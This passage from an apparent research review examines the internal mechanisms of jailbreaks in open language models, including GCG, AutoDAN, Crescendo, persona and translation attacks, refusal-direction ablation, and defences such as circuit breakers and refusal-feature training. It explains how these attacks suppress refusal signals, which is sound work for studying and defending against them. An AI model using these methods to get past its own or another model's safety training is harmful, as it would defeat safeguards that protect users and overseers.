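These measurements concern the model's output, but its activations may contain information about harm that the output doesn't reflect. Zhang and colleagues could separate harmful replies from harmless ones using activations at template tokens inserted into the reply, but the signal was much weaker at the last token the model had written. Even inserting just the word that names the assistant's role worked far better than inserting a line break. So a model can have the information it needs to recognise a harmful reply even when that information is only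 weakly present in the activations it uses to write the next token.

### Tracking the signals token by token

As Llama 2 7B wrote a few replies, He and colleagues recorded their probe's reading at each token, along with the activity of the refusal and agreement heads they had identified earlier.

With a harmless request, the agreement head stayed active and the probe stayed on the safe side throughout. With a plain harmful request, the refusal head was strongly active early in the reply, and the probe was on the refusal side for the first tokens. A DeepInception prompt, which wraps the request in nested fiction, produced nearly the same head activity and probe readings as the harmless request. With the AutoDAN prompt, the refusal head was active at first and the model refused, as with the plain harmful request. Later, the head's activity fell, the probe left the refusal side, and the model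 began to answer.

These are single examples, and the AutoDAN curve is hard to interpret. The probe may partly detect refusal instead of harm, so its early readings may only reflect the apology the model is writing. The refusal head was also most active early in the ordinary refusal, so a later decline doesn't by itself explain why only the AutoDAN reply turned into an answer. Holding the head at its early level for the rest of the AutoDAN reply would test whether the decline matters.

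He and colleagues also compared jailbreaks that the model answered directly with those it refused at first. For a similar shift in the two heads, the probe scored the prompts refused at first as less safe. Together, the readings at the end of the prompt therefore give some information about how the reply will open, but they don't explain the later change.

A small study of a medical model suggests that safety concerns and refusal arise at different times. *What the model knows but does not say* (2026) translated the model's internal states into words as it processed overtly unsafe clinical requests. The model went on to refuse 14 of them. Safety concerns appeared while it was still reading 11 of those 14, and in none of 20 harmless requests. Signs of an explicit refusal appeared during reading in only five of the 14, but were present in all 14 once the model was writing. In six other cases,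 the model showed the same safety concerns but no refusal formed, and it complied. This resembles the separation between harmfulness and refusal that Zhao and colleagues found, except that here the two also differ in when they appear.

How long a refusal signal lasts may matter more than whether it appears. *Beyond Token Positions* (2026) studied diffusion language models, which fill in a whole answer over many rounds of revision instead of writing from left to right. In LLaDA 8B, refusal signals appeared in 98% of unsafe answers and 100% of safe ones, but they lasted much longer in the safe ones. Chat models that write one token at a time may behave differently, since they can't revise their opening words.

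### The same jailbreak under different system prompts

Text that comes before a jailbreak can also change how well it works. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, define an operational state as the condition that earlier context puts a model in. That context could include a long conversation, but they changed only the system prompt. They kept the jailbreak text the same and compared a default state with five others, each created by a short description of a personality trait such as openness or agreeableness.

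In 18 of 21 combinations of model and attack, at least one personality prompt raised the jailbreak's success rate above its default. The largest increase was in Llama 2 7B, where a description of a conscientious person raised one attack's success rate from 2% to 58%. A description of an agreeable person lowered AutoDAN's success rate on Llama 3.1 8B from 54% to 2%. No harmful request succeeded without a jailbreak, with or without a personality prompt.

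The increase in Llama 2 7B may be specific to the main test. On two other sets of requests, the same attack never succeeded on that model in any state. But those tests used phrase matching to judge success, while the main test used GPT-4, so the results aren't directly comparable.

To look for a matching internal signal, Park and colleagues ran 50 jailbroken requests through Llama 2 13B in each of the six states and recorded the activation at the last token of the prompt. They trained a linear probe to distinguish successful jailbreaks from failed ones, then projected the activations onto the probe's direction and averaged the results for each state. These averages had a correlation of 0.94 with the states' attack success rates.

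That number is less informative than it looks, because a good probe makes a high correlation almost inevitable. Suppose successful prompts have an average projection of 3 and failed ones −1, whatever the state. If a share s of prompts succeeds in some state, its average projection is

3s − (1 − s) = 4s − 1

A state with a 6% success rate would average −0.76, and one with 38% would average 0.52. All the states would lie on a straight line, with a correlation of exactly 1, even if the system prompts only changed how many jailbreaks succeeded. The correlation is also based on at most six states.

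In a better test, Park and colleagues applied the direction to system prompts that had played no part in finding it. They used 15 role prompts that users had shared online, such as one for a philosophy tutor. The correlation dropped to 0.61, which accounts for about 37% of the variation between prompts. They note that the probe may partly detect features of a particular collection of prompts. They present the relationship as predictive, not causal. Showing that the direction causes jailbreaks to succeed would take an intervention.

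### Conversations that lead up to a harmful request

Multi-turn jailbreaks can work even when no single message looks plainly harmful. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues, 2025) examines one called Crescendo, which starts with innocent questions and builds on the model's own answers. The tests used Llama 3 8B and a version with circuit breakers, a form of training that pushes the model's activations on harmful content away from their usual values. Earlier work had found that circuit breakers cut the success rate of unfamiliar single-turn attacks to an average of 3.8%. Automated Crescendo attacks succeeded 54.2% of the time against the version with circuit breakers and 64.2% of the time against the original model.

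The researchers then examined five successful conversations in detail. They trained probes on the tokens of harmful and harmless replies to single prompts, and the probes classified more than 99% of new tokens correctly. Next, they ran the final harmful reply from each conversation through the model with different amounts of the preceding conversation. Because the reply stayed the same, any change in the probes' outputs had to come from the context.

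When the researchers included more turns of the conversation, the probes generally classified fewer of the reply's tokens as harmful. The drop was usually sharpest when they added the second-to-last turn. When they replaced the whole conversation with a direct harmful request, the probes scored the same reply as much more harmful.

Part of the first drop may have a simpler cause. The last message in a Crescendo conversation can be a vague follow-up question that makes little sense alone. With only that message as context, the reply seems unrelated to the question. Restoring the previous turn makes the reply a natural continuation, which could change the activations whether or not the conversation is harmful.

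In a further test, putting the whole history into a single user message gave nearly the same readings and generally still worked as a jailbreak, so it makes little difference whether the template marks the earlier answers as the model's own. In another, blocking attention to those answers increased the share of tokens classified as harmful in some conversations but had little effect in others, where the user's messages probably matter more.

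Bullwinkel and colleagues conclude that Crescendo keeps the model in a "benign" region at every turn, so nothing triggers a refusal. They acknowledge that their probes, trained only on single prompts, may respond to some other difference between those prompts and a conversation. They also read only the reply's tokens, where Zhang and colleagues found weaker signs of harm than at inserted template tokens. Reading the template tokens late in a Crescendo conversation would show whether the model fails to represent the harm. All five conversations were successful attacks, so they can't show whether the readings stay higher when the model refuses.

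### Drift away from the assistant persona

A model may also start to behave harmfully in a long conversation that contains no jailbreak. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied this in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B in *The Assistant Axis*. They had each model play 275 characters, from consultants to ghosts, and averaged its activations over the replies. They then subtracted this average from the average for the model's ordinary replies to get a direction, the Assistant Axis, which measures how closely the model keeps to its usual persona.

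Other language models then simulated users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each of four subjects. The tested models stayed close to their usual position on the axis during coding and writing tasks, but moved much further away in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI.

Lu and colleagues conclude that a model's position on the axis depends more on what the user has just written than on where the model was before. The content of the latest message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model moved from its previous reply. A long conversation may therefore cause drift mainly by leading users to write different messages, rather than through small changes that build up over many turns.

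The researchers tested whether the axis is related to harm in two-turn conversations. The model first answered an unrelated question while playing a character, then received a harmful question. The further its first reply was from the assistant end of the axis, the more often it answered the second question harmfully, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. Distance from the assistant persona therefore accounts for about 15% to 27% of the variation in harmful answers. The choice of character also matters. An angel and a demon are about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

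Lu and colleagues used 1,100 jailbreaks that assign the model a persona to test for a causal effect. These produced harmful replies 65.3% to 88.5% of the time, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the same kinds of question without a persona. Steering the models towards the assistant end greatly reduced harmful replies, but refusals rose only slightly, and only in some models. In most cases the model still engaged with the question but gave a harmless answer. So persona jailbreaks may change the kind of answer the model gives, as well as whether it refuses.

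They also tried a gentler intervention called activation capping, which changes an activation only when it falls too far from the assistant end:

new h = h − v · min(h·v − τ, 0)

Here h is the activation, v is the axis (scaled to length one) and τ is the lowest projection allowed. If τ is 5 and the projection is 2, the formula adds 3v to raise the projection to 5. If the projection is 7, nothing changes. Capping activations at several layers of Qwen and Llama cut harmful replies to the persona jailbreaks by nearly 60% without reducing scores on four tests of general ability.

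All of these causal tests used short prompts. For long conversations, the evidence that capping helps comes from case studies. In one, Llama 3.3 70B moved steadily away from the assistant end while talking to a simulated user in distress and eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts. Capping reduced this harmful behaviour. The example suggests the same direction matters over many turns, but it can't show how often drift leads to harm.

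### Refusal signals during reasoning

Reasoning models write a chain of thought before they answer, which puts hundreds or thousands of tokens between the request and the reply. Their opening words also reveal less about whether they will refuse. *First Token Matters* (2026) converted activations at the start of the reasoning into next-token predictions. The deep layers favoured openings like "Okay" and suppressed words that typically begin a refusal, whether or not the model eventually refused. Anyone looking only at the first word would therefore expect the model to comply in both cases.

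Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, trained a linear probe on the activations at the end of refusals and of ordinary helpful replies, then applied it to every token from the start of the prompt to the end of the reasoning. In models with weak safety training, the probe's refusal score rose, levelled off about as high as in well-trained models, and then fell sharply at the fixed tokens that close the reasoning. Phi-4 and Qwen3-Thinking, which resisted harmful requests better, showed little or no drop.

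The researchers found a small number of attention heads, mostly in the deeper layers, that push the score down at those closing tokens. Disabling them, with a cutoff of 3%, brought the attack success rate below 10%. For comparison, two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 had attack success rates of about 31% and 32% on JailbreakBench without intervention. This is evidence that the heads affect whether the model refuses, but Yin and colleagues caution that disabling heads can damage other abilities and that models can partly compensate for the loss.

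They interpret the high score during the reasoning as an intention to refuse that the model later suppresses. But they trained the probe on refusals of harmful requests and on helpful replies from a general chat dataset, so it could detect harmful subject matter as well as refusal. A model that reasons about a dangerous topic might score highly without being close to refusing, and the score could fall when the model turns from the topic to the format of its answer. Benign requests end with the same closing tokens and show no such drop, but their scores were never high, so this comparison can't rule out that explanation.

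A later paper, *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026), also questions how much the reasoning changes the outcome. A probe could already predict from the beginning of the reasoning whether the model would refuse, and passages that appeared to weigh up safety had only a limited effect on the final reply. These results are compatible with *First Token Matters*, since activations can contain information about the outcome that the first word doesn't reveal. They fit less well with the idea that a model intends to refuse until the last few tokens, though the drop may happen at the end of the reasoning and still be predictable from the start.

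Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, tested the role of the written reasoning by changing it. They steered DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B away from refusing requests it would normally refuse, under different conditions:

| Condition | Refusals reversed |
|---|---|
| Original reasoning kept | 39% |
| Reasoning removed | 70% |
| New reasoning written under steering | 94% |

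When the researchers stopped steering but kept the new reasoning, 48% of the final effect remained. The text of the reasoning can therefore carry a decision forward even after the activations that produced it return to normal, because the model rereads that text at every later step. A single reading of the activations would miss this.

Yang and colleagues found that reasoning protects refusals, but Yin and colleagues found that the model refused more often when they cut its reasoning short and made it answer at once. These findings seem to conflict, and both studies included the same distilled Llama model. The results may differ because the studies examined different requests. Yang and colleagues started from requests the model refuses, where the reasoning presumably favours refusal. Yin and colleagues tested harmful requests more generally, including many the model answers, where longer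 reasoning may lead towards an answer. In that case, reasoning would strengthen whichever outcome it was already leading towards, as one would also expect if the outcome is predictable from the start.

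## Do the explanations carry over to other models, languages and sizes?

Researchers often present their explanations of jailbreaks as general, but most come from studies of a few small open models. For example, He et al. call the mechanisms they found "model-agnostic", but all five models they studied are either Llama models or Vicuna models, which are fine-tuned versions of Llama.

### Three claims about generality

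An explanation can carry over to another model in three ways, and each needs its own evidence:

- The same method finds a similar structure there.
- The same component or vector has the same effect there.
- The same jailbreak works there for the same reason.

Arditi and colleagues found a refusal direction in 13 models, but they computed a new one for each. This shows that the method works on many models, but it doesn't show that a direction from one model would stop refusals in another. Researchers often can't test this, because models differ in how many components their activations have.

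The same method can find a refusal direction in two models even if the direction from one doesn't work in the other, as a made-up example shows. Suppose model P refuses when the first component of an activation is above 2, and model Q refuses when the second component is. A harmful request has the activation (4, 1) in P and (1, 4) in Q, and a harmless one has (1, 1) in both. Difference-in-means finds a refusal direction in each model, (3, 0) in P and (0, 3) in Q. Subtracting (3, 0) from the harmful request's activation gives (1, 1) in P, so P answers, but (−2, 4) in Q, so Q still refuses.

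Suppose a role-play prompt jailbreaks both models. It might lower the first component in P, while in Q it leaves the activation unchanged and raises the threshold for refusing from 2 to 5. Someone who saw only the replies couldn't tell which change had happened in which model.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) took refusal directions from one language and applied them to other languages within the same model (*Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*). Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) examined whether models that represent text similarly are vulnerable to the same jailbreaks (*Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*).

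### Which models the evidence comes from

The last column of this table shows how strong the evidence is. The weakest evidence is a pattern that accompanies jailbreaks, the next strongest is an intervention, and the strongest is tracing from prompt to reply.

| Study | Models | Attacks | Grade of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arditi and colleagues | 13 Qwen, Yi, Gemma and Llama models, 1.8B–72B; jailbreak tested in Qwen 1.8B | One suffix | Intervention for refusal, pattern for the suffix |
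| Ball and colleagues | Vicuna 7B and 13B, Qwen1.5 14B, MPT 7B, three Llama models (3B–13B) | 12–14 types; two or three for Llama | Intervention |
| Kirch and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 3B, Gemma 7B, Qwen2.5 7B, Ministral 8B | 35 methods | Pattern; interventions on plain requests only |
| Zhao and colleagues | Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, Qwen2 7B | Suffixes, templates, persuasion | Intervention for the directions, pattern for the jailbreaks |
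| *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* | Gemma 2 2B; some tests on Qwen2.5 1.5B and Llama 3.1 8B | GCG suffixes | Tracing |
| He and colleagues | Llama 2 7B and 13B, Llama 3 8B, Vicuna 7B and 13B | Seven attacks | Pattern |
| Yin and colleagues (2026) | Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B | Several kinds | Pattern; interventions on plain requests only |
| Deng and colleagues | Llama 2 7B, Qwen2.5 7B | One change to the prompt's layout | Intervention |
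| Bullwinkel and colleagues | Llama 3 8B, with and without circuit breakers | Crescendo | Mostly pattern |
| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku, size undisclosed | One disguised request | Tracing |
| Lu and colleagues | Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B, Llama 3.3 70B | Personas | Intervention |
| Wang and colleagues | Mainly Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B | Translation | Intervention |
| Angell and colleagues | 20 Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, 0.5B–70B | 33 types | Pattern across models, plus a training experiment |

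Nine of these 13 studies examined jailbreaks only in models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. Those models all belong to the Llama, Vicuna, Qwen or Gemma families, except MPT 7B and Ministral 8B. Lu and colleagues are the main exception to this size range, but they tested only persona jailbreaks.

The tracing evidence is even narrower, because the table's two tracing studies rest on one small open model and one prompt to Haiku. In the study of GCG suffixes, researchers ran attention knockout and activation patching only on Gemma 2 2B. They used Qwen2.5 1.5B and Llama 3.1 8B only to check how widely suffixes work and what suppressing the hijacking does.

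The results also differed widely between the three models. On average, a suffix made for a single request worked on 35% of all test requests in Qwen2.5, 11% in Gemma 2 and 2% in Llama 3.1. Suppressing the hijacking worked best in Gemma and least well in Llama. Llama is the largest of the three, but the models also come from different families, so size may not be the reason.

### Shared heads and shared ancestry

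He et al. found the same refusal and agreement heads in Vicuna 7B as in Llama 2 7B, and the important heads also matched between the two 13B models. They conclude that training a model to follow instructions barely changes its core refusal circuit.

That is a reasonable conclusion about fine-tuning, but it is weak evidence that different models develop the same circuit. Vicuna started from Llama's weights, so it probably inherited these heads. In two models trained from scratch, there is no reason for heads with the same number to do the same job. A better test of generality would look for heads with the same function, wherever they are in each model.

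Even when two models both have a refusal head, the same jailbreak can affect it differently in each. The table shows the activity of the refusal head that the researchers identified in each model, scaled so that 1 is that model's average for plain harmful requests.

| Prompt | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Llama 3 8B | Vicuna 7B | Vicuna 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless request | −0.08 | 0.06 | 0.56 | 0.43 | 0.11 |
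| DeepInception | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.11 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| ReNeLLM | 0.38 | 0.04 | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.29 |
| CodeChameleon | 0.48 | 0.27 | 0.43 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| GCG | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.99 | 0.73 |

DeepInception, the nested-fiction attack, almost eliminates the head's activity in Llama 2 7B but leaves it at about three-quarters of its normal level in Vicuna 7B. ReNeLLM and CodeChameleon don't reduce it in Vicuna 7B at all. These figures are averages that include failed attacks, which may explain some of the differences. Still, even when two models share a head, a jailbreak can affect it differently in each.

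The researchers report that attacks get past their probes in similar ways in the 7B and 13B models, and infer that the core vulnerabilities don't depend on scale. But DeepInception's effect on the refusal head is very different in the two Llama 2 models. Comparing 7B and 13B models also provides little evidence about models ten times larger.

### MPT 7B as the exception

Ball and colleagues tested seven models, but five are Llama models or derived from one. Models with a common origin tend to give similar results, so each extra one adds less evidence. Statisticians estimate the effective number of independent cases among n related ones as

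n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

where r is the correlation between their results. If r were 0.8, the five related models would count as about 1.2 independent ones. The true correlation is unknown, but the study is closer to a comparison of three families (Llama, Qwen and MPT) than of seven separate models.

Subtracting one jailbreak's vector stopped other jailbreaks in all three model families. The proposed reason is that jailbreaks suppress a harmfulness signal, but this did not fit MPT 7B well, because that model's jailbreak vectors worked almost as well without their harmfulness component.

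Some jailbreaks also worked less often on MPT than on other models. GCG worked on 12.8% of requests to MPT, compared with 58.8% for Qwen1.5 14B and about 86% for the two Vicuna models. Prompts that rule out refusal phrases worked on 83.5% of requests to Vicuna 13B but 32.4% of those to MPT.

MPT may refuse, or fail to refuse, for different reasons from the other models, or the method may have missed its harmfulness direction. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that a single contrast between harmful and harmless prompts may miss part of how a model represents harm. Computing a second direction with another method or other prompts would help decide between these explanations. MPT is the only model in the study from outside the Llama and Qwen families, so the results can't show whether MPT is unusual or the others are.

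### Refusal in 14 languages

Wang and colleagues translated English requests into 13 other languages, including Arabic, Korean, Polish and Yoruba, with Google Translate. They gave each model 572 harmful requests per language, translated the replies back into English, and used a classifier to determine whether the model had complied.

They also measured how clearly the activations separate harmful requests from harmless ones, using a silhouette score. For each prompt, this is

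(b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is the average distance to prompts of the same kind and b is the average distance to prompts of the other kind. If a is 2 and b is 4, the score is 0.5. If the two groups overlap completely, it is close to zero. The table gives results for two of the models.

| Language | Llama 3.1 8B: complied | Llama 3.1 8B: separation | Gemma 2 9B: complied | Gemma 2 9B: separation |
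|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.9% | 0.50 | 0.4% | 0.31 |
| German | 3.5% | 0.22 | 1.4% | 0.29 |
| Chinese | 11.9% | 0.23 | 3.1% | 0.28 |
| Thai | 10.0% | 0.24 | 4.5% | 0.28 |
| Yoruba | 82.9% | 0.32 | 56.6% | 0.23 |

The researchers then computed refusal directions separately in different languages. Ablating the English direction made the models comply with far more harmful requests in every language. Directions from German, Chinese and Thai had much the same effect. In all three main models, ablating any one of them raised compliance to close to 90% or above in the languages where the model normally refuses. Adding a direction reduced compliance to nearly zero in most languages.

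The directions from different languages were also roughly parallel. Together with the interventions, this is good evidence that a model uses much the same refusal direction across languages. But within each model, all the languages share one set of weights, and the researchers computed new directions for each model, so "universal" in the title refers to languages, not models.

The choice of prompts may have made the directions look more alike. Before computing a direction, the researchers removed harmful requests that the model wasn't inclined to refuse in that language. This filtering ties the direction to refusal, but it also excludes many of the cases in which refusal fails.

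Ablating the English refusal direction in Gemma raised compliance in Yoruba from 57% to 87%, and adding it cut compliance to 28%. The direction clearly has some effect in Yoruba, even though Gemma often fails to refuse requests in that language. This is a partial exception to Wang and colleagues' claim that the direction transfers only between languages in which the model already refuses reliably.

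That pattern resembles mismatched generalisation. The model can refuse in any of these languages, but a translated request may not activate the refusal direction strongly enough. In the researchers' plots, the requests that got past refusal lay between the harmful and harmless groups. When they shifted the activations of refused requests towards those of answered requests, 20% to 70% succeeded. Shifting activations the opposite way restored nearly all the refusals.

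The researchers attribute the weakness to poor separation between harmful and harmless requests. Among the five languages in the table, this fits Gemma, which complies with more harmful requests as separation, measured by the silhouette score, falls. It doesn't fit Llama, which separates harmful from harmless requests better in Yoruba than in German but answers far more harmful requests in Yoruba. The researchers suggest that Llama's Yoruba score is misleading because the harmful prompts are tightly clustered. If so, the silhouette score isn't a reliable measure of the weakness.

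They also measured separation at the layer where they extracted the refusal direction, and note that the model probably recognises harm in an earlier layer. So we can't tell from the results whether the model fails to recognise the harm in a Yoruba request, or recognises it but doesn't refuse. Some responses counted as compliance may not answer the request. In Nguyen and colleagues' tests, many apparent successes with rare languages were only translations of the request.

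### Do similar models share jailbreaks?

A jailbreak that works on one model may fail on another. In early experiments, Ball and colleagues reused existing GCG suffixes, which worked on only about 3% of requests to Vicuna 13B. They later said they had relied too heavily on claims that suffixes transfer. With suffixes optimised for each request and model, the success rate was 85.5%.

The first figure was low because those particular strings didn't transfer, since GCG itself worked well on Vicuna. An analysis of activations for the reused suffixes would mostly have covered failed attacks. A failed transfer is therefore poor evidence that two models have different vulnerabilities.

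Angell and colleagues studied how jailbreaks transfer between 20 open models. They applied 33 jailbreak types to 313 harmful requests, which gave 10,329 prompts, and had each model answer every prompt ten times. A judge scored each reply from 0 to 1. To measure transfer from one model to another, they defined a prompt's strength as its average score on the first model, and counted the prompt as successful on the second if its best reply there scored at least 0.5.

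To compare two models, the researchers ran 10,000 harmless prompts through both and recorded the last token's activation at a layer about 80% of the way through each model. For every prompt, they found the 100 other prompts with the closest activations in each model. Similarity is the number of neighbour links found in both models divided by the number found in either. If the models share an average of 50 neighbours out of 100, the similarity is 50/150, or 0.33. This method works even when the models' activations have different numbers of components.

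A jailbreak's strength on one model always predicted its success on a similar model fairly well. Predictions between less similar models were sometimes good and sometimes poor. High similarity therefore seems to be sufficient but not necessary for shared vulnerability.

Similar models often come from the same developer, so similar safety training could explain some of this pattern by making them vulnerable to the same prompts. The researchers also chose the layer that best predicted transfer, which may make the relationship look stronger than it is.

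To test whether similarity itself matters, they increased it by training one model (the student) to imitate another (the teacher) from a different family. They trained the student on the teacher's replies to 52,000 harmless instructions, but not on any of the teacher's replies to harmful requests. They also trained it on its own refusals of harmful requests so that it wouldn't lose its ability to refuse.

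They did this with three pairs:

- Llama 3.1 8B taught Qwen2.5 7B.
- Qwen2.5 7B taught Llama 3.2 3B.
- Gemma 2 27B taught Qwen2.5 14B.

In the third pair, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42, so the average number of shared neighbours rose from about 44 to 59 out of 100. Similarity rose by 0.10 to 0.12 in the other two pairs. Afterwards, prompts that were strong on the student worked better on the teacher in all three pairs, and so did suffixes optimised against the student.

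This is better evidence than the comparison of existing models, because the researchers changed how similar the models were themselves. But the training also changed which prompts were strong on the student. Suppose 100 jailbreaks were strong before training and 40 of them worked on the teacher. If training made the student harder to jailbreak, perhaps only the 50 strongest would still count as strong, and 30 of those might work on the teacher. The transfer rate would rise from 40% to 60% even if the models had become no more alike.

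Testing the same prompts on an unrelated third model would help rule out stronger prompts as the cause. If they also worked better on that model, the prompts' strength would explain the result, rather than the student's similarity to the teacher. A student trained on a different model's harmless replies would be another useful control.

The experiments by Angell and colleagues don't establish their conclusion that jailbreaks exploit a flaw in how models represent text, and not just gaps in safety training. They measured how similarly two models represent harmless prompts, but not how a jailbreak changed the harm or refusal signals in either model. Models with similar representations might also have the same gaps in their safety training.

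### Larger models and other architectures

Two results suggest that jailbreaks may act more consistently in larger models. Ball and colleagues found that jailbreak vectors resembled each other most in their two largest susceptible models, Vicuna 13B and Qwen1.5 14B. Among models with at least 14 billion parameters, Angell and colleagues found a stronger link between how similar two models are and how well jailbreaks transfer between them. But that group has only six models (15 pairs), and three of them are successive versions of Llama 70B.

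There is less evidence on other kinds of model, and some methods seem to need changes to work on them. Ordinary ablation made the recurrent model Hermes Eagle produce nonsense, but the affine edit worked. Yin and colleagues found that the refusal signal in reasoning models falls sharply at the end of the reasoning, which a measurement at the end of the prompt would miss. Several of those reasoning models are Llama or Qwen models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, so they aren't fully independent of the families already studied. In three vision-language models, successful jailbreaks shifted activations more than failed ones, but this doesn't show that these models use the same heads or directions as text-only models.

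In a mixture-of-experts model, a router sends each token to a few of many separate MLPs, so a jailbreak could change which MLPs process a request as well as what those MLPs compute. Researchers could still look for a refusal direction in the residual stream in the same way, but results about a particular MLP would also depend on how often the router sent tokens to it.

### What outsiders can't test in closed models

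Outside researchers can send prompts to a closed model and read its replies. This lets them measure whether a jailbreak transfers, or change one part of the jailbreak at a time, as Wei and colleagues did with GPT-4. They can't see the model's activations, so they can't check whether the jailbreak lowers a harmfulness signal or a refusal signal. They also can't ablate a direction, patch an activation or block attention, because they don't control the model's computation.

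Refusals are harder to interpret in closed models because they may come from the model itself or from a separate filter that checks the prompt or reply. The developer may also add a system prompt that users can't see, and system prompts can strongly encourage refusals, as in Llama 2. A jailbreak could therefore suppress the model's own refusal and still fail because something else, such as a filter, blocked the reply.

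Developers can run the missing experiments, as Anthropic did with Claude 3.5 Haiku, but outsiders can't repeat them on the same model. Outsiders could instead train an open model to imitate the closed one and study the copy. But after Angell and colleagues trained such copies, the student they describe in most detail still differed from its teacher on about 41 of every 100 neighbours, so a mechanism found in a copy would only be a hypothesis about the original.

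## Can internal signals predict or stop a jailbreak?

If an internal signal explains why jailbreaks work, it should predict jailbreaks that researchers didn't use to find it, and restoring it should bring back refusals without making ordinary answers worse. In earlier attempts, Kirch and colleagues' probes mostly failed on unseen attacks, while subtracting jailbreak vectors stopped many attacks but made the models less capable.

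### Restoring the refusal direction

Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, tested restoration more directly. They collected successful jailbreaks of Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B from four sources: GCG, PAIR, AutoDAN and human-written templates. On average, all four shifted activations away from the refusal direction. The researchers then ran the jailbreaks again, but held the projection onto that direction at its average for harmful requests without an attack:

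new h = h − (h·r)r + mr

Here h is the activation, r is the refusal direction (scaled to length one) and m is the average projection. In the earlier two-component example, r is (1, 0) and m is 4, so the jailbroken prompt's activation changes from (1.5, 2) to (4, 2).

All four attacks then largely stopped working. This is better evidence of a common cause than the experiments with jailbreak vectors, because the researchers changed only one component and only returned it to its usual level for harmful requests. But restoring that level might cause refusals regardless of how the jailbreak worked.

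Tests on harmless prompts would help settle this. Yu and colleagues report that MMLU scores fell by at most 0.8 points and that scores on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, changed by at most 0.17 on a ten-point scale. A model that refused ordinary questions should have done much worse on MT-Bench. Yu and colleagues attribute these scores to restoration in their text, but their table labels them with the abbreviation for ablation, the opposite intervention. If the label is right, the scores don't measure how restoration affects performance.

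### Training a model to refuse without the direction

The same researchers then fine-tuned the models to refuse harmful requests while ablating the refusal direction about half the time. During ablation, the models had to rely on other differences between harmful and harmless requests. Training also included harmless requests with helpful answers. The researchers recomputed the direction every four steps because training changes it.

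The table compares this method's attack success rates with those of two other methods. Ordinary refusal training used the same examples without ablation. Continuous adversarial training alters the model's input with changes found by a search and does not use the refusal direction.

| Model and attack | Original | Ordinary refusal training | Continuous adversarial training | Training with ablation |
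|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, GCG | 27.1% | 28.3% | 11.8% | 13.3% |
| Llama 3 8B, PAIR | 29.9% | 29.1% | 16.1% | 11.5% |
| Mistral 7B, GCG | 63.5% | 57.5% | 19.9% | 16.6% |
| Mistral 7B, PAIR | 69.7% | 43.4% | 45.7% | 21.8% |
| Gemma 7B, GCG | 61.4% | 54.7% | 14.9% | 11.6% |
| Gemma 7B, PAIR | 38.4% | 29.5% | 14.8% | 8.75% |

Adding ablation to ordinary refusal training clearly helped. But continuous adversarial training gave similar protection against GCG, so ablation's protection against GCG is weak evidence that the attack works through the refusal direction. Ablation protected better against PAIR than continuous adversarial training did, and needed about a tenth of the computation.

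Training also changed the model's refusal mechanism. Ablating the refusal direction made the original Llama answer 53.3% of harmful requests, but the trained version only 10.4%. A single direction therefore explains refusal less well in the trained model than in the original.

Some GCG prompts still worked on the trained Llama, often by making it reply in another language or in slang. Yu and colleagues suggest computing the direction from more varied prompts, since they computed theirs mostly from standard English instructions.

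### Circuit breakers

Circuit breakers target the harmful answer instead of the missing refusal. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, trained models with two objectives. With h for an activation in the original model and h′ for the same activation in the model being trained, training minimises

- max(0, cos(h, h′)) on harmful text
- |h − h′| on ordinary text

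The first training loss pushes activations on harmful text towards a right angle with their original values, so that later layers can no longer use them in the same way. The second keeps activations on other text as they were. Training with both losses cut the average success rate of harmful requests from 38.1% to 3.8% in Llama 3 8B and from 76.7% to 9.8% in Mistral 7B. These averages cover ten test settings, one of which used no attack.

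General ability hardly changed, but Llama's refusal rate on WildChat, a collection of real user conversations, rose from 2.2% to 6.2%. Models trained on one category of harm resisted similar categories best, so harmful answers probably don't all share a single internal state.

Zou and colleagues also tested whether they could stop jailbreaks by only monitoring for harmful activations. They trained probes on the same data and replaced the reply with a refusal if the probe flagged any token. They set the threshold so that the probes and the circuit breakers refused about equally often on WildChat. Across five test settings on Llama, the average attack success rate fell from 32.6% to 9.0% with a linear probe, 6.8% with a small neural network and 3.1% with circuit breakers. The probes achieved most of this reduction without changing how the model processes a request.

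Later evaluations were less favourable. Crescendo still succeeded more than half the time in Bullwinkel and colleagues' tests. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) notes that stronger attacks tailored to individual inputs also defeat circuit breakers.

### Skipping layers that respond to a jailbreak

*Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (Kadali and Papalexakis, 2026) tests a defence that needs no further training of the model. The defence looks for layers whose activations distinguish jailbreaks from benign prompts, then skips those layers.

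For each layer, they stacked the activations from many prompts into a three-way array, indexed by prompt n, token position t and component k. They approximated this array as a sum of 20 simple patterns:

X[n, t, k] ≈ a₁[n]b₁[t]c₁[k] + … + a₂₀[n]b₂₀[t]c₂₀[k]

The 20 values a₁[n] to a₂₀[n] summarise prompt n. The researchers trained a classifier on these values for each layer, and did the same for each layer's attention output. Across eight models, the classifiers separated jailbreaks from benign prompts well, even in early layers.

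To score a new prompt, the method projects each layer's activations onto the patterns and computes

p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ)

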